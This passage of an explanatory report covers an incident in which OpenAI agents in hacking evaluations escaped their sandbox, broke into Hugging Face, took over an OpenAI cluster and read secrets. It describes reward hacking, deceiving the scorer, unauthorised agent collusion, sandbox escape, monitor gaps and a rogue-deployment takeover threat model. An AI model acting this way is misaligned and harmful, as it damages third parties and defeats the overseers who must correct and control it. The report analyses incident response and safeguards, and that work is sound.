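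None of these agents had been asked to hack anything. OpenAI says it tries to fix broken training tasks, but that at its scale it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended. As a result, models in training were repeatedly given tasks they could complete only by breaking the rules, and training sometimes rewarded them for doing so. Getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

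OpenAI gives two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its machine, used that control to change the time, and was also rewarded. Rewards make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned them, so each such success taught it to look for weaknesses in its surroundings when a task seemed blocked.

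After the incident, OpenAI used its models' chains of thought to measure how common such behaviour had become. In one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model, the rate of out-of-bounds probing (agents testing or exploiting systems outside their task) rose as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training that rewarded models for working together through an official tool.

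The probing figures cover only part of one training run, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked them. A habit that grows during training is a likely cause of similar behaviour later, but confirming that it was the cause here would require training a comparable model without those rewards. The research model's particular training also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* reports that GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, chained several exploits to try to fetch a solution from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have improvised message boards in other incidents.

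OpenAI's word "outlier" is partly justified, since only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents it launched used the main board. But the 90% figure for agents already on the board suggests that the attack was close to normal behaviour once an agent was stuck, had time left and could see others cheating. OpenAI's training had repeatedly produced the first two conditions, and sometimes the third. July differed mainly in scale, with so many agents running at once on a shared server, some for days.

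The choice of Hugging Face also had a precedent. On 13 May, eight weeks before the July attack, another agent in the training run with the missing protein file searched the web for the file and didn't find it. The agent, which was not taking a hacking test, reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face and used a credential somebody had left exposed to look for the file there.

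## Detection, repair and the dispute over testing offensive capability

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the alerts from its security systems, and it discovered the intrusion through a group of related alerts. It cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, about two days after they first read secrets from one of its servers. According to noze, Hugging Face should have raised the severity of its alerts during the attack but did not. The weekend may have been part of the problem. About two-thirds of the recorded actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, and the repairs that Hugging Face announced on 16 July included a system that alerts a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The company also closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing credentials.

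Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the attacker's log. They reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first sent the log to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

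Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model received more attention than the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. He was guessing which models had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

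He complains more broadly that safeguards hold back defenders while attackers work without them, and METR's experience supports this. Wijk and colleagues met the same kind of blocking when they began analysing the transcripts, and could proceed only after OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it did not claim that the refusals had prolonged the intrusion. It advised other companies to vet a model they can run themselves before they need one. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber abilities.

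### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Willison's notes on the Black Hat talk list this contact under 16 July. OpenAI says it found no evidence until 20 July that its agents were involved.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine. Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created network entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

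The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The agents read the secrets at 14:43. At 17:34, an agent captured the flag for a CyberGym task with a working attack on the assigned software, as the test required. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

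OpenAI noticed its agents because they attacked OpenAI itself, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found the break-in to its own systems.

The two investigations connected on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace credentials they had found among files that agents had stored on Organization 1's platform. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face therefore already had evidence linking the intrusion to OpenAI, although OpenAI does not say when anyone at Hugging Face recognised the link.

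The Decoder, citing Reuters and an interviewee named Wolf, reports that the two companies did not communicate until around 20 July. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, which dates the contact to 17 July, unless the report refers to communication about OpenAI's role.

### Containment and repairs

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It later removed the package server from the sandboxes.

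OpenAI took longer to deal with the models. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked away their weights, the files that hold a trained model. But it did not stop all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it until 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Until then, OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list of where these models were running.

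As part of its longer-term repairs, OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another service, as the July agents did through the package server. Workloads that need it can use a controlled cache instead. Code written by models must run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. With these changes, a single flaw in a package server should no longer be enough to give a model internet access.

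OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought. Before July, its monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It requires monitoring of Astra-class models whenever they use tools.

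Under its new escalation rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had this rule applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:00, well before the agents read the secrets. The rule would also have made it harder to justify the responders' decision on 27 June to let the run continue when they knew the alert was real. OpenAI is still building the tools that would stop a run automatically if nobody answers.

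OpenAI is changing its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. To address the reward hacking it found in its training runs, it is making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

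On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and restarted two days later. OpenAI attributes the stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of Astra, its next major model, and not only to the breach.

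### Would the new safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". It also says the set-up it uses for its products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI produced both figures itself after the breach, and the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded safeguards.

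The first claim rests on running monitors over records of the incident. For its wider review, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. It does not say how much of that tuning went into the version used for this claim. If much of it did, the monitor was tested on an incident it had been tuned to catch, and the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

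Küsters also argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and a team that receives hundreds of false alarms a day may ignore the real one. The July agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, so a monitor that works on them may do worse on agents that reveal less.

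Even so, a day's warning would have been valuable. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so an alert on 9 July or early on 10 July could have prevented the break-in if staff had stopped the runs. It might not have prevented the escape, since agents had already reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. How staff respond to an alert probably matters as much as how early it comes, since OpenAI received real alerts on 27 June and 19 July but did not stop the agents in time.

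The 100-fold figure has weaker support. It comes from a new evaluation that counts how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the plain instructions it gives research models with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a product. It identifies the product as ChatGPT in one part of its report and as Codex, its coding tool, in another, where it describes the work as "preliminary experiments". OpenAI does not publish the number of runs or the starting rate, and writes only that the tendency "can drop" by this much, so the figure may be the best of several results.

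OpenAI also does not name the model it tested. It had locked away the research model by 28 July, so the result may come from a different one. A hundredth of the roughly 700 attackers would still be about seven, and in July a single agent found Hugging Face credentials for all the others. But with so few agents cheating, the message board might never have become useful.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, the second model that checks risky actions, on some of the July runs, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is more direct evidence than the 100-fold figure because it uses the agents' actual behaviour, but OpenAI chose which runs to test.

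### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. METR and Redwood published their own report, but their investigation was also limited. The agreed terms covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how much damage it did or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, which ended on 13 July, so they did not examine the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster six days later.

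OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, except the broad terms of the arrangement. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and they changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

Critics argued that this would not count as independent in any other industry. They pointed out that OpenAI could cut text it disliked and decline to invite anyone in after the next incident. Some wanted laws that would require companies to cooperate with outside investigators and give those investigators powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

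METR concedes part of this in its defence. Wijk and colleagues write that their work depends on good relations with companies, that they did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators, and that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They point out that OpenAI answered questions openly, twice invited them back and supplied more data when they found gaps.

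The defence is fairly convincing for the questions they were allowed to answer. They published findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI, including an explanation of the attack that differs from OpenAI's own, and they listed the limits that critics then used against them. The defence does not extend to the questions that OpenAI excluded. The public has only OpenAI's own account of how training produced the behaviour and whether the repairs are adequate.

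METR had itself proposed a higher standard in late July, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, under which companies would keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to interview staff, read full transcripts, run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model with parts of its data removed to find what had caused the behaviour.

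At OpenAI, the investigators received most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report is best seen as one of these narrower investigations.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent. Hugging Face had its own logs, but agreement between the accounts is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the companies had not worked together.

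### Legal and official questions

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, a self-copying program from 1988 that also began as an experiment. He also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

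The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program onto the internet on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it. That difference would probably matter under a law that is largely about intentional access. Schneier's question still exposes a gap, because the agents did things that would be crimes if a person had done them, but no person decided to do them.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

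European reporting rules may not apply to the incident. Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the EU's AI Act because the law exempts testing before a product goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the narrower point that the rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach, which was never meant for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already a commercial product. An exemption for testing makes sense when a test affects only the company running it, but this one also affected Hugging Face.

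### Warning shot or security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a personal assessment that was much more alarming than the joint report. She called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. She thought it was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

Cotra bases her argument on the change from earlier cases, which mostly involved single agents that edited a test or read an answer file, to July, when hundreds of agents cooperated for days on ways to defeat the scorer. She expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its later models. Her six-month forecast covers only setting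 up the rogue deployment, not a takeover.

The events of 19 July give Cotra some support, since agents reached both administrator control and credentials for the monitoring tool. But her "more than half" is a personal judgement with no agreed scale behind it. The investigators also found that the July agents had little interest in deceiving people, and a lasting hidden deployment would require such deception. Cotra replies that the agents could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. That is plausible, but it doesn't address whether they wanted to deceive people.

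Others see the breach mainly as a failure of ordinary security. Axios and The Next Web both stress that OpenAI had warnings beforehand. Some critics asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no outside connection. Agents need software packages, but OpenAI could perhaps have copied these in before the test. The Decoder, citing TIME, quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them."

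OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Its technical report says only that an earlier response was possible, but the companion post says that some early signals "should have" triggered one. The post also adopts the phrase "warning shot" and describes the event as evidence that loss of control is now possible.

The security failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why so many then broke into another company. Incidents elsewhere suggest that the problem is not OpenAI's alone. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Wijk and colleagues link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. According to The Decoder, Google and Meta were among the companies that supplied internal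 models for METR's May *Frontier Risk Report*, which documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### The case for testing with safeguards off

Testing without safeguards still has a purpose. OpenAI argues that it has to know what a model can do before it can design protections for it. Attackers may get around those protections, and Willison points out that the restrictions on a model anyone can download can probably be trained away. A developer that never tested its model without safeguards would learn what the model could do only when someone else used it in an attack.

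The breach strengthens the argument because it showed that the models could find unknown flaws in live systems without seeing the source code. ExploitGym does not measure this ability, since it gives agents both the flaw and the code. But much of the harm fell on Hugging Face and Modal's customer, and neither had agreed to take part in the test.

A company can reduce that risk and still measure offensive capability. Classifiers that refuse hacking work lower the score, but a properly closed network and monitoring that only observes the agent do not. OpenAI left out both the classifiers and the monitoring, although it only needed to remove the classifiers. Its new rules require monitoring even when an evaluation runs without classifiers.

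Some critics want developers to retire ExploitGym because many of its tasks may be impossible. Removing only the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model has solved would be less drastic, but it would also remove the hardest solvable tasks, which are the most useful for measuring stronger models. OpenAI reported in August that its internal version of ExploitGym was still disabled after the containment work, and that even lower-risk cyber evaluations needed clearance before resuming.
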